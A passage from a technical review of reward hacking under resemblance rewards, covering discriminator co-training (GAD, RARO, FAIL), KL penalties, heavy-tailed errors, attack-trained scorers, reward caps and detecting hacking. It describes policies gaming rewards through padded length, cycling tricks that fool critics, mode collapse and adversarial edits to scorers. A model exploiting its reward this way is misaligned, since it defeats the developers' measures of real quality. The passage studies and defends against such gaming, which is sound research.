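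For the frozen version, the team fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator on its answers for two more passes, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD showed no such reward hacking over thousands of steps.

Overshooting could explain part of this if the teacher wrote long answers more often than the student did. But the fine-tuned students' answers were about as long as the teacher's on average, so favouring length in general would not have helped the discriminator much in telling them apart. The discriminator probably also gave inaccurate scores to answers unlike those it had been trained on.

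The co-trained students drifted in the same direction, though much less. Their answers to these prompts were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while fine-tuning kept answers close to the teacher's length. A discriminator that tracked the student perfectly would have penalised the extra length. The longer answers may have been better, but automatic judges can also overrate length, as GPT-4 did with the 710-word answers described earlier. The team chose which version of each student to report partly for acceptable answer length, so these figures may understate the drift.

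GAD depends on keeping the student and the discriminator evenly matched. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, slightly below fine-tuning alone, and 49.7 without its own warm-up. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, which fits the earlier finding that a discriminator can be too good to learn from.

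Co-training the discriminator doesn't guarantee variety either, because the student may be unable to match the teacher. In a toy test with ten possible outputs, the teacher's distribution had several peaks, but the student could produce only one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the student's outputs over all the peaks and the gaps between them, while GAD concentrated them on the peaks the student could reach.

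### Old failures can return

A co-trained discriminator sees only the student's latest answers, so it can lose the ability to recognise earlier failures. For example, if the student goes from inventing facts to refusing to answer, the discriminator then trains on refusals and no longer on invented facts. Invented facts may later score well again.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, from Meta, keeps a pool of the student's recent answers, each stored with its prompt and the teacher's answer. The student's side of the discriminator's training data becomes a mixture:

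q = (1 − ρ) · π + ρ · h

Here π is the current student, h is the distribution of answers in the pool, and ρ is the pool's share, which the team set to one half. The student still trains only on fresh answers.

In the paper's worked example, the teacher writes A 80% of the time and the current student 20%, as above, but the pool is split evenly. The mixture then contains 35% A and 65% B, and the gap between the scores is

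log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = 2.01

Without the pool, the figure is 2.77. If the student's share of A is only temporarily low, the pool keeps the discriminator from adjusting too much in response.

The pool also brings back a little of the overshoot. If the student reaches 80% while the pool is still evenly split, the gap is 0.77 instead of zero, so A still earns more. The effect fades as newer answers replace the old ones. Meta's pool held 4,096 comparisons, enough for about 16 training steps, so it caught up quickly. A pool that kept the student's earliest answers throughout training would behave more like a frozen discriminator.

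The team compared the method with GAD using the same teacher and two students, training each method three times. Three language models graded the answers to four sets of questions, and the table shows averages over those sets.

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
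| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points, and it helped on every set of questions with every judge. These comparisons overlap heavily because the judges graded the same answers. The table also provides a second test of GAD, which beat fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

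Before each update, the team checked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's. In one run of 748 updates, this accuracy fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with the pool. Each time, the discriminator was overrating the student's answers. A single run is weak evidence about such rare events, and the accuracy depends on the student as well as the discriminator.

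The average accuracy, which was about 90% with either method, is more informative. It would fall to 50% if a student matched its teacher. The students therefore stayed far from the point where a co-trained discriminator's scores even out, so the experiments barely tested this theoretical protection against overshooting.

### Scores that are too close together

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a different weakness in GAD, which comes from the way the student uses the scores. GAD trains the student with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares the eight answers to the same prompt:

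advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm needs the discriminator to rank the student's answers against one another, but the pairwise loss only trains it to score the teacher's answer above all of them.

The loss can even favour giving all the student's answers the same score. If the teacher's answer scores 3 and two student answers score 0 and 2, the average loss is 0.18. If both student answers score 1 instead, their mean is unchanged but the loss falls to 0.13. Cui and colleagues prove that, for any fixed mean, equal scores give the lowest loss.

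GRPO magnifies small score differences because it divides by the standard deviation. With two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 2 or by 0.02. A gap of 0.02 may be noise, yet the student learns from it as strongly as from a gap of 2. For the same reason, the push towards A in the earlier example doesn't weaken as the student nears 80%. It continues until the scores change order, so the student may oscillate around the teacher's frequency instead of settling there.

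In a rerun of GAD with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, the scores in about 8.5% of groups had less than 15% of the overall spread. This share hardly changed during training. In a smaller Llama student, doubling the number of answers per prompt reduced the share only slightly.

To fix this, the team adds a penalty during discriminator training that pulls each group's sorted scores towards the spacing of a bell curve. For eight answers, the targets lie 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below the group's average. Then, before computing the advantages, the team standardises the scores and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the signs. Scores of 0.5 and 1.5 become 0.35 and 1.84, so large differences grow and small ones shrink.

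With the remedy, fewer than 2% of groups had such a small spread, and each of those groups contained eight identical answers. The table gives scores on held-out chatbot prompts, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

| Student | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with respaced scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 47.06 | 48.44 | 50.19 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.43 | 46.05 | 47.36 |
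| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45.99 | 46.51 | 49.07 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43.04 | 42.57 | 44.68 |

Ordinary GAD did worse than fine-tuning for the smallest student. For the larger Qwen student, the penalty alone lowered the score to 47.52 after one pass, and the power step alone raised it to 48.88, so most of the gain came from combining them.

The penalty that respaces the scores could create false differences between answers when a student matches its teacher, because an ideal discriminator would give all the student's answers the same score. This is unlikely to matter while the discriminator can still easily tell the student's answers from the teacher's.

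### A critic that compares and reasons

Cai and colleagues' Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) also trains its critic alongside the policy. In the basic form described earlier, the critic labels each answer "expert" or "policy". This task gets harder as the policy improves, and against a perfect policy the critic can do no better than chance, so the rewards become noise.

In the full method, the critic reads the expert's answer and the policy's side by side, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. With the best settings for a small model on mathematics, the critic received a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. Guessing gives an average reward of 0.5, so a tie is the better choice unless the critic has more than a 55% chance of picking correctly. The policy received 1 if the critic picked its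 answer and 0.6 for a tie. A policy as good as the expert can therefore get a steady reward instead of a random one.

The same language model serves as both the policy and the discriminator. Training uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so small differences in reward don't become large advantages.

During development, the team saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. As the critic learned to reject one trick, the policy moved to another, and it could return to the first once the critic no longer detected it. In response, the team stored all the policy's past answers and drew half of the critic's training examples from them.

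On DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41.3% with the store and 35.4% without it, about the same as after supervised fine-tuning (35.7%). This is stronger evidence than Meta's that forgetting does damage, because the team observed the cycling and measured accuracy by checking answers automatically. Removing the tie option reduced accuracy to 38.6%, and removing the side-by-side comparison reduced it to 36.9%.

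The table compares RARO with the alternatives on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. For poetry, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% correct | 54.4% correct | 57.7% correct |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% correct | 57.5% correct | 66.2% correct |
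| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% of poems preferred | 25.0% of poems preferred | Not possible |

Overshooting does little harm in the first two tasks. If an expert solves 80% of problems correctly, a policy that solves them all is still acceptable. Poetry is more like the example with A and B, because many different poems are good. Training was least stable on this task. The rewards of both the policy and the critic fluctuated, as did the score on held-out prompts, though the overall trend was upward. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the fluctuations reflected genuine differences in taste or a flaw in the training.

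### Fixed similarity against a learned verdict

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed similarity reward with a discriminator trained alongside the policy. Both used DINO, an encoder trained on unlabeled images. The policy was the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, and the reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image.

The fixed reward was the cosine similarity between the DINO embeddings of the generated picture and the reference. For the discriminator, the team kept DINO frozen and trained a small classifier on top of it. The classifier scores the embedding of the whole picture and those of randomly chosen patches, and the reward combines the two scores with weights of 7 and 3. The classifier was updated ten times for every generator update, far more often than the discriminator in the music experiment.

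Twelve experienced evaluators compared pictures for 100 prompts. They preferred the discriminator's version for image quality in 66.3% of comparisons and for aesthetics in 75.2%. They also preferred its aesthetics to the original generator's in 72.4% of comparisons.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from co-training, because it also changed what the reward measured. The fixed reward measured how close a picture was to a particular reference, while the discriminator scored how much it looked like reference pictures in general. Testing a frozen version of the same discriminator would have isolated the effect of co-training. Both rewards also miss differences that DINO's features don't capture, because the encoder never changed.

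In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues started with PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. They retrained it only when the generated pictures scored higher on average than the references, which they took as a sign of hacking. The retraining taught PickScore to score the references higher. This rule would work well in the example with A and B, because under the frozen scores the teacher's average is 0.83, and the student's average passes that exactly when its share of A passes 80%.

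The retrained version reached a PickScore of 22.78, nearly the same as the 22.82 from training on the frozen model, and evaluators preferred its pictures for quality 70% of the time. Adding a KL penalty to the frozen version limited the score to 21.84, barely above the original generator's 21.70. Retraining didn't remove all of PickScore's bias, though, and the pictures still tended to be somewhat worse in quality than the original generator's.

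### Hacking and collapse on FLUX.1-dev

Promptfoo's vulnerability database entry *Reward Hacking Via Adversarial Imitation* seems to contradict these results. According to the entry, discriminators built on encoders such as DINO leave the image generator FLUX.1-dev open to reward hacking, with oversaturated colours, unnatural fine detail and mode collapse. The entry summarises a paper and cites no independent reproduction.

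That paper, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, is largely favourable to co-training. The team trained FLUX.1-dev on 13,000 pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each prompt. They built most of their discriminators on Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both the picture and the prompt, and tried two ways of using the result:

- **Gradients.** The generator learns how each small change to a picture would alter the discriminator's score.
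- **Scores only.** The generator learns only the score of each finished picture, as in the language experiments.

The table gives scores for following prompts and for aesthetics, both from automatic judges.

| Training | Steps | Prompt following | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| Frozen Qwen, gradients | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
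| Frozen Qwen, gradients | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Frozen Qwen, scores only | 50 | 55.81 | 8.03 |
| Co-trained Qwen, gradients | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Co-trained Qwen, scores only | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |
| Co-trained DINO, gradients | 400 | 60.65 | 10.28 |
| Co-trained DINO, scores only | 400 | 64.23 | 11.30 |

The frozen and co-trained Qwen models had the same design, so comparing them is cleaner than the comparison with DINO similarity. With the frozen model, the measured reward kept rising while both quality scores fell between steps 50 and 400.

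The co-trained DINO discriminator was the weakest of those the team tested with gradients, but it still beat supervised fine-tuning on both measures. The database entry therefore overstates the degradation by describing it as severe, and its figures differ from those in the paper's conference version.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for DINO's weaker result. It can't read the prompt, and its smaller capacity may make its gradients easier to hack. The scores-only result supports the second reason, because DINO did almost as well as Qwen there without reading the prompt. Mao and colleagues also used only the scores of their DINO discriminator, which may be why it worked well for them.

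The database entry also lists a failure with HPSv3, a model that predicts people's preferences, but that model was frozen. Training on HPSv3 alone gave a prompt-following score of 58.50. Adding the co-trained discriminator limited the damage, raising the score to 60.88, but training on the discriminator alone gave 62.17.

Comparing fresh attempts with good examples may account for much of the improvement, even without a discriminator that learns to tell how good each attempt is. Ma and colleagues also tried a method that always treats the reference picture as better than the generator's latest attempt. It scored 62.83 for prompt following after 400 steps, slightly above the co-trained discriminator with gradients.

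The strongest counter-evidence in the paper is that a generator trained only on the discriminator's scores improved very quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps, despite a co-trained discriminator and a KL penalty. A generator trained with the discriminator's gradients improved more slowly and was still stable after 2,000 steps. Using only scores made a weak discriminator harder to exploit, but it also made long training less stable.

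Ma and colleagues traced the collapse to a few pictures that had drifted unusually far from the starting model and dominated the updates. They then excluded any picture whose estimated divergence was more than two standard deviations above the batch average. The generator then trained for 800 steps without collapsing and scored 65.49 on prompt following.

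## Safeguards common to all three kinds of reward

Developers can apply most other safeguards to a density reward, a discriminator or an embedding similarity. Many of these safeguards only correct errors in how the reward measures resemblance, so they offer little protection when the measurement is accurate but the highest-scoring output is not what developers want.

### KL penalties in practice

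A KL penalty limits the damage from both kinds of error but corrects neither. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because the policy still maximises the same faulty score, only within a smaller range.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much a penalty protects image quality and how much it limits gains in reward. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw legible text, and rewarded it for how accurately a program could read the text. In 600 steps without a penalty, accuracy rose from 58% to 92%, but the pictures' score on HPSv3, which was not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.32. With a penalty, the HPSv3 score was 9.89, but accuracy was only 86%. When the team trained the generator to draw the right number of objects, it succeeded 77% of the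 time without a penalty, 56% with a weak one and 41% with a stronger one.

The penalty can also preserve the starting model's mistakes, because outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a tiny model that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 questions, their checker accepted one wrong answer as well as the right one. Of the starting model's accepted answers, 12.8% were wrong, and that share would be the same at the exact optimum under a KL penalty, for any β.

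Ordinary training departed from this optimum. The wrong answer's share fell to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer, but averaged 16.0% when all 64 questions had the same one. With a learning rate three times higher, the share of this single wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points. A network uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding an answer to one question makes that answer more likely for the others. This suggests that a resemblance reward is most dangerous when it overrates the same output for many prompts, as BLEURT did with the hotel passage. A developer with limited time should fix such flaws first. In the multiplication test, true accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors.

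### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that very large errors are rare, but not rare enough. Formally, for every a > 0,

e^(ax) · P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows

Suppose a policy copies the starting model except that, with probability 10/t, it produces an output with a measured reward above t. This raises the average reward by at least 10 for any large t. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the starting model when the starting model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e^(−t) (a light tail).

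| t | How often the policy exceeds t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same increase in reward for almost no penalty. Nearly all its outputs are unchanged, and if the enormous rewards come from errors, the true reward doesn't improve. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

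If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on random text and text from a chatbot, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Outputs with large errors may also tend to be bad, in which case light-tailed errors don't guarantee that weakening the penalty helps.

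Many resemblance rewards can't have this problem. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, and the log-probability of a text never exceeds 0. An ideal discriminator's logit has no upper limit, but its tail is light. The density ratio averages at most 1 over the policy outputs the discriminator trained on, so at most a fraction e^(−t) of them can have a logit above t. Real discriminators and density models of images have no such guarantee.

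### Avoiding sharp peaks and new directions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the KL penalty with a charge on the steepness of the objective:

average reward − γ ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

One safeguard is to penalise large gradients during training, on the theory that hacked outputs often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the output greatly alters its score. In an experiment that trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as judge, the gradient grew as hacking began, and the penalty prevented the hacking. The theory covers only sharp errors, but a density reward that favours bland reviews could have a broad, flat maximum that is still wrong.

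*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same penalty on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.39 with the penalty and 0.19 without it. After two passes, it was zero with or without the penalty.

Their own remedy is to train the model briefly on clean examples with supervised learning, record the main directions in which the weights change, and then restrict reinforcement learning to those directions. With five directions in each weight matrix, the true reward was still 0.529 after two passes. Reference data could supply the clean examples for a resemblance reward, but this preliminary study tested only one model and one kind of loophole.

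### Penalising only the doubtful outputs

He and colleagues' own method, GARDO, applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of the pictures in each batch. It selects those that score much better on the training reward than on two other models, one for aesthetics and one for human preference:

doubt = share of the batch beaten on the training reward − average share beaten on the other two models

If a picture scores higher than 95% of the batch on legible text but higher than only 20% and 30% on the other two models, its doubt is 0.70. If the three figures are 95%, 85% and 75%, its doubt is 0.15, and it probably won't be penalized.

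GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy when the two differ too much, or after a set number of steps. To protect variety, if a picture's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by the picture's distance from the most similar picture for the same prompt. The table shows results for the legible-text task.

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
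| None | – | 58% | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 92% | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Penalty on every picture | 600 | 86% | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 600 | 91% | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 92% | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 96% | 9.51 | 21.03 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and kept the HPSv3 score near its starting level, although the score slipped with longer training. On a second task, which tested whether pictures matched complex prompts, HPSv3 fell to 9.27 under GARDO but rose to 10.17 with an ordinary penalty. The reported scores from the two models that measure doubt aren't independent evidence, because GARDO also used those models to help choose which pictures to penalise.

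The selective penalty addresses errors of the measure, but not an error of the objective if all the models share the wrong maximum. Updating the reference model can make an error of the objective worse, because under an ordinary KL penalty each round of training multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Suppose a developer trains a perfect imitator of the four restaurant reviews to the optimum on log-probability with β = 1, and resets the reference to the current policy after each round. After ten rounds, the policy writes A 96% of the time, the same as after one round with β = 0.1.

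### Using several scoring models

A developer can average several encoders or reward models, or use the lowest of their scores. This works best when the models make different mistakes. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average of k models has error variance

σ² · ( c + (1 − c)/k )

With five models, the variance falls to 0.2σ² when the correlation is zero, but only to 0.68σ² when it is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, adding more models cannot bring the variance below 0.6σ².

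Training copies of one reward model on the same data may do little to prevent reward hacking. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. They trained five models on the same data with different learning rates and random starting points. The averaged model prevented hacking for one pass through the data but not for two.

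If two encoders both ignore prices, both will give a high score to a review with the wrong price. Combining BLEURT with COMET or BERTScore worked better because the policy could not score well on both metrics with the hotel passage. Adding accurate models can't fix an error in the objective, as with the five models of the biased coin.

Updating the scoring models during training doesn't necessarily remove a shared blind spot. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that make such blind spots persist.

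### Training the scorer on attacks

Developers can also look for a scoring model's errors before the policy exploits them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made edited copies of texts during training and penalised the scoring model whenever an edited copy scored higher than the original. The edits included spelling mistakes, word swaps and irrelevant sentences. They also trained the models to withstand small changes to the token embeddings.

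The tests covered several kinds of scorer, including embedding models that rank search results by cosine similarity and reward models that judge chatbot answers. For the first three attacks, the table shows the average number of edits needed to make a bad text score higher than a good one, with failed attacks counted as 512 edits. For the last attack, it shows how often adding an irrelevant sentence raised a good text's score.

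| Attack | Embedding model, before | Embedding model, after | Reward model, before | Reward model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and word-order changes | 63 | 163 | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the model's gradients | 16 | 24 | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps for plausible words | 34 | 44 | 49 | 83 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 31.2% | 10.4% | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The attacks became harder but remained possible. With enough edits, both kinds of word swap still succeeded every time against the embedding model. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another, so the team combined four kinds of training.

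They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in separate runs with an ordinary reward model and with attack-trained ones. The policies drifted less from their starting point with the attack-trained rewards. With the weaker KL penalty, a language-model judge preferred the policy from the moderately attack-trained reward in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These gains are small but statistically significant. Less drift is consistent with less hacking, but drift would also fall if the policy learned less from the reward.

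This study did not train a policy on the embedding model's scores, so the benefit for similarity rewards is still a guess. This kind of training addresses errors in the measure, mainly the kinds the developer thought to include.

### Capping, clipping and ranking

A cap gives the same reward to every output above a chosen score. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter chatbot on a reward model and found that hacking began when the average reward passed about 6. Lowering the cap reduced hacking.

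They also compared ways of reshaping the reward, including clipping it to within one standard deviation of its running average and rescaling it using the lowest and highest rewards so far. Their own method subtracted the reward of a reference answer and put the result through a sigmoid, which rises quickly at first and levels off at 1. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, adjusted for answer length. The right-hand column uses the version of each policy that did best on a separate set of prompts.

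| Method | Win rate at the end of one pass | Win rate of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| No reshaping | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The policy's peak quality was about the same under every method, but whether that quality lasted depended heavily on the method. Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the policy's average reward. With the sigmoid, quality lasted even through two passes, although Fu and colleagues expect any policy to hack its reward eventually if training continues long enough.

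A fixed cap can partly correct a flawed objective. If a developer caps a density reward at the average log-probability of human text, more predictable text gets no extra reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy toward the most probable review. But very dull text still gets the full reward, while unusual human text gets less. A sigmoid doesn't change which output scores highest, so it only slows the policy's approach to a wrong maximum.

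Ranking attempts at the same prompt, as *NOVER* does, also limits extreme scores, but a hack that ranks first still earns the top reward.

### Adding a task reward

If software or a person can check part of the task, the developer can add that check to the resemblance reward. The model may still drift towards whichever reward is easier to earn. Li and colleagues defined this problem as multi-reward hacking and demonstrated it by rewarding language models for correct mathematics and for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

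| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights on correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity rewarded only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Short, correct solutions existed, but the model learned to guess in a few tokens. Reducing the weight on brevity didn't help because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short one has an advantage of 2.65 whether the weight on brevity is 0.5 or 0.1. When the second reward was for negative answers instead of brevity, a weight of 0.1 was safe for the larger model but ruined a smaller one.

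Their remedy makes the second reward depend on the first. With both rewards equal to 0 or 1, the formula is

r = correct · (1 + λ · brief) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct one earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing.

None of their second rewards measured resemblance, but a stock phrase can be easier to produce than a correct answer, so the same drift is plausible. The review developer could reward resemblance only when the review states the facts of the visit correctly. This would block both kinds of error whenever they lead to false statements. But if the check required nothing more than the facts in the prompt, the policy could still pass by repeating "Greek restaurant, slow service".

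### Noticing that hacking has begun

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent measure falls. In Deng and colleagues' unprotected run, the training reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 by the end of the first pass and to zero by the end of the second.

The independent measure should be able to catch failures that the reward misses. For an embedding reward, it could be another encoder or a panel of human raters. For a discriminator, it could be a second discriminator trained from scratch. For a density reward, the developer can check whether the policy's text has become more predictable than human text. A factual or practical test is better than any of these.

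Developers can detect some warning signs without a second model. One is a rise in answer length, which more than doubled for Fu and colleagues' unprotected policy. For image generators, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) lists visual artefacts, oversaturated colours and a monotonous style. Repeated phrases can reveal padding, and near-identical outputs for different prompts can reveal generic writing or mode collapse. Developers should check for the same signs in the reference data, because people also repeat themselves.

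The table shows an invented example of a policy that writes reviews and is rewarded for their cosine similarity to human reviews. It covers three checkpoints, or saved versions, of the policy.

| Reading | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 800 | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 | – |
| Similarity under a second encoder | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 | – |
| Raters who prefer it to the starting model | 54% | 63% | 48% | – |
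| Reviews with all facts correct | 81% | 86% | 74% | 97% |
| Average length in words | 48 | 52 | 83 | 50 |
| Reviews that repeat a four-word phrase | 3% | 4% | 19% | 3% |
| Reviews nearly identical to one for another prompt | 2% | 5% | 31% | 4% |

Of these three checkpoints, the developer should keep step 400. The training reward is highest at step 800, but scores from the second encoder, the raters and the factual test have all fallen by then. The reviews' length, repetition and similarity to one another have also moved far from the human figures, which suggests that the policy is padding a stock review. The best version may lie between steps 400 and 800, so the developer could restart from step 400 and check more often.

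A single bad reading would be weaker evidence. If 200 raters each compare one pair of reviews, a result of 63% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. A fall to 60% could easily be due to chance, while a fall to 48% is about three times the standard error of the difference. It might be sensible to decide before training begins to stop training when two independent measures fall at two checks in a row, and then return to the last checkpoint before the decline.

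A held-out measure loses its value if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each gets a rating with an independent standard error of 3.4 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 6 points too high. Repeated selection also favours checkpoints with flaws the measure doesn't detect, even though the policy never trained on it. The developer therefore needs a final test that plays no part in choosing the checkpoint and uses new prompts and preferably different raters.
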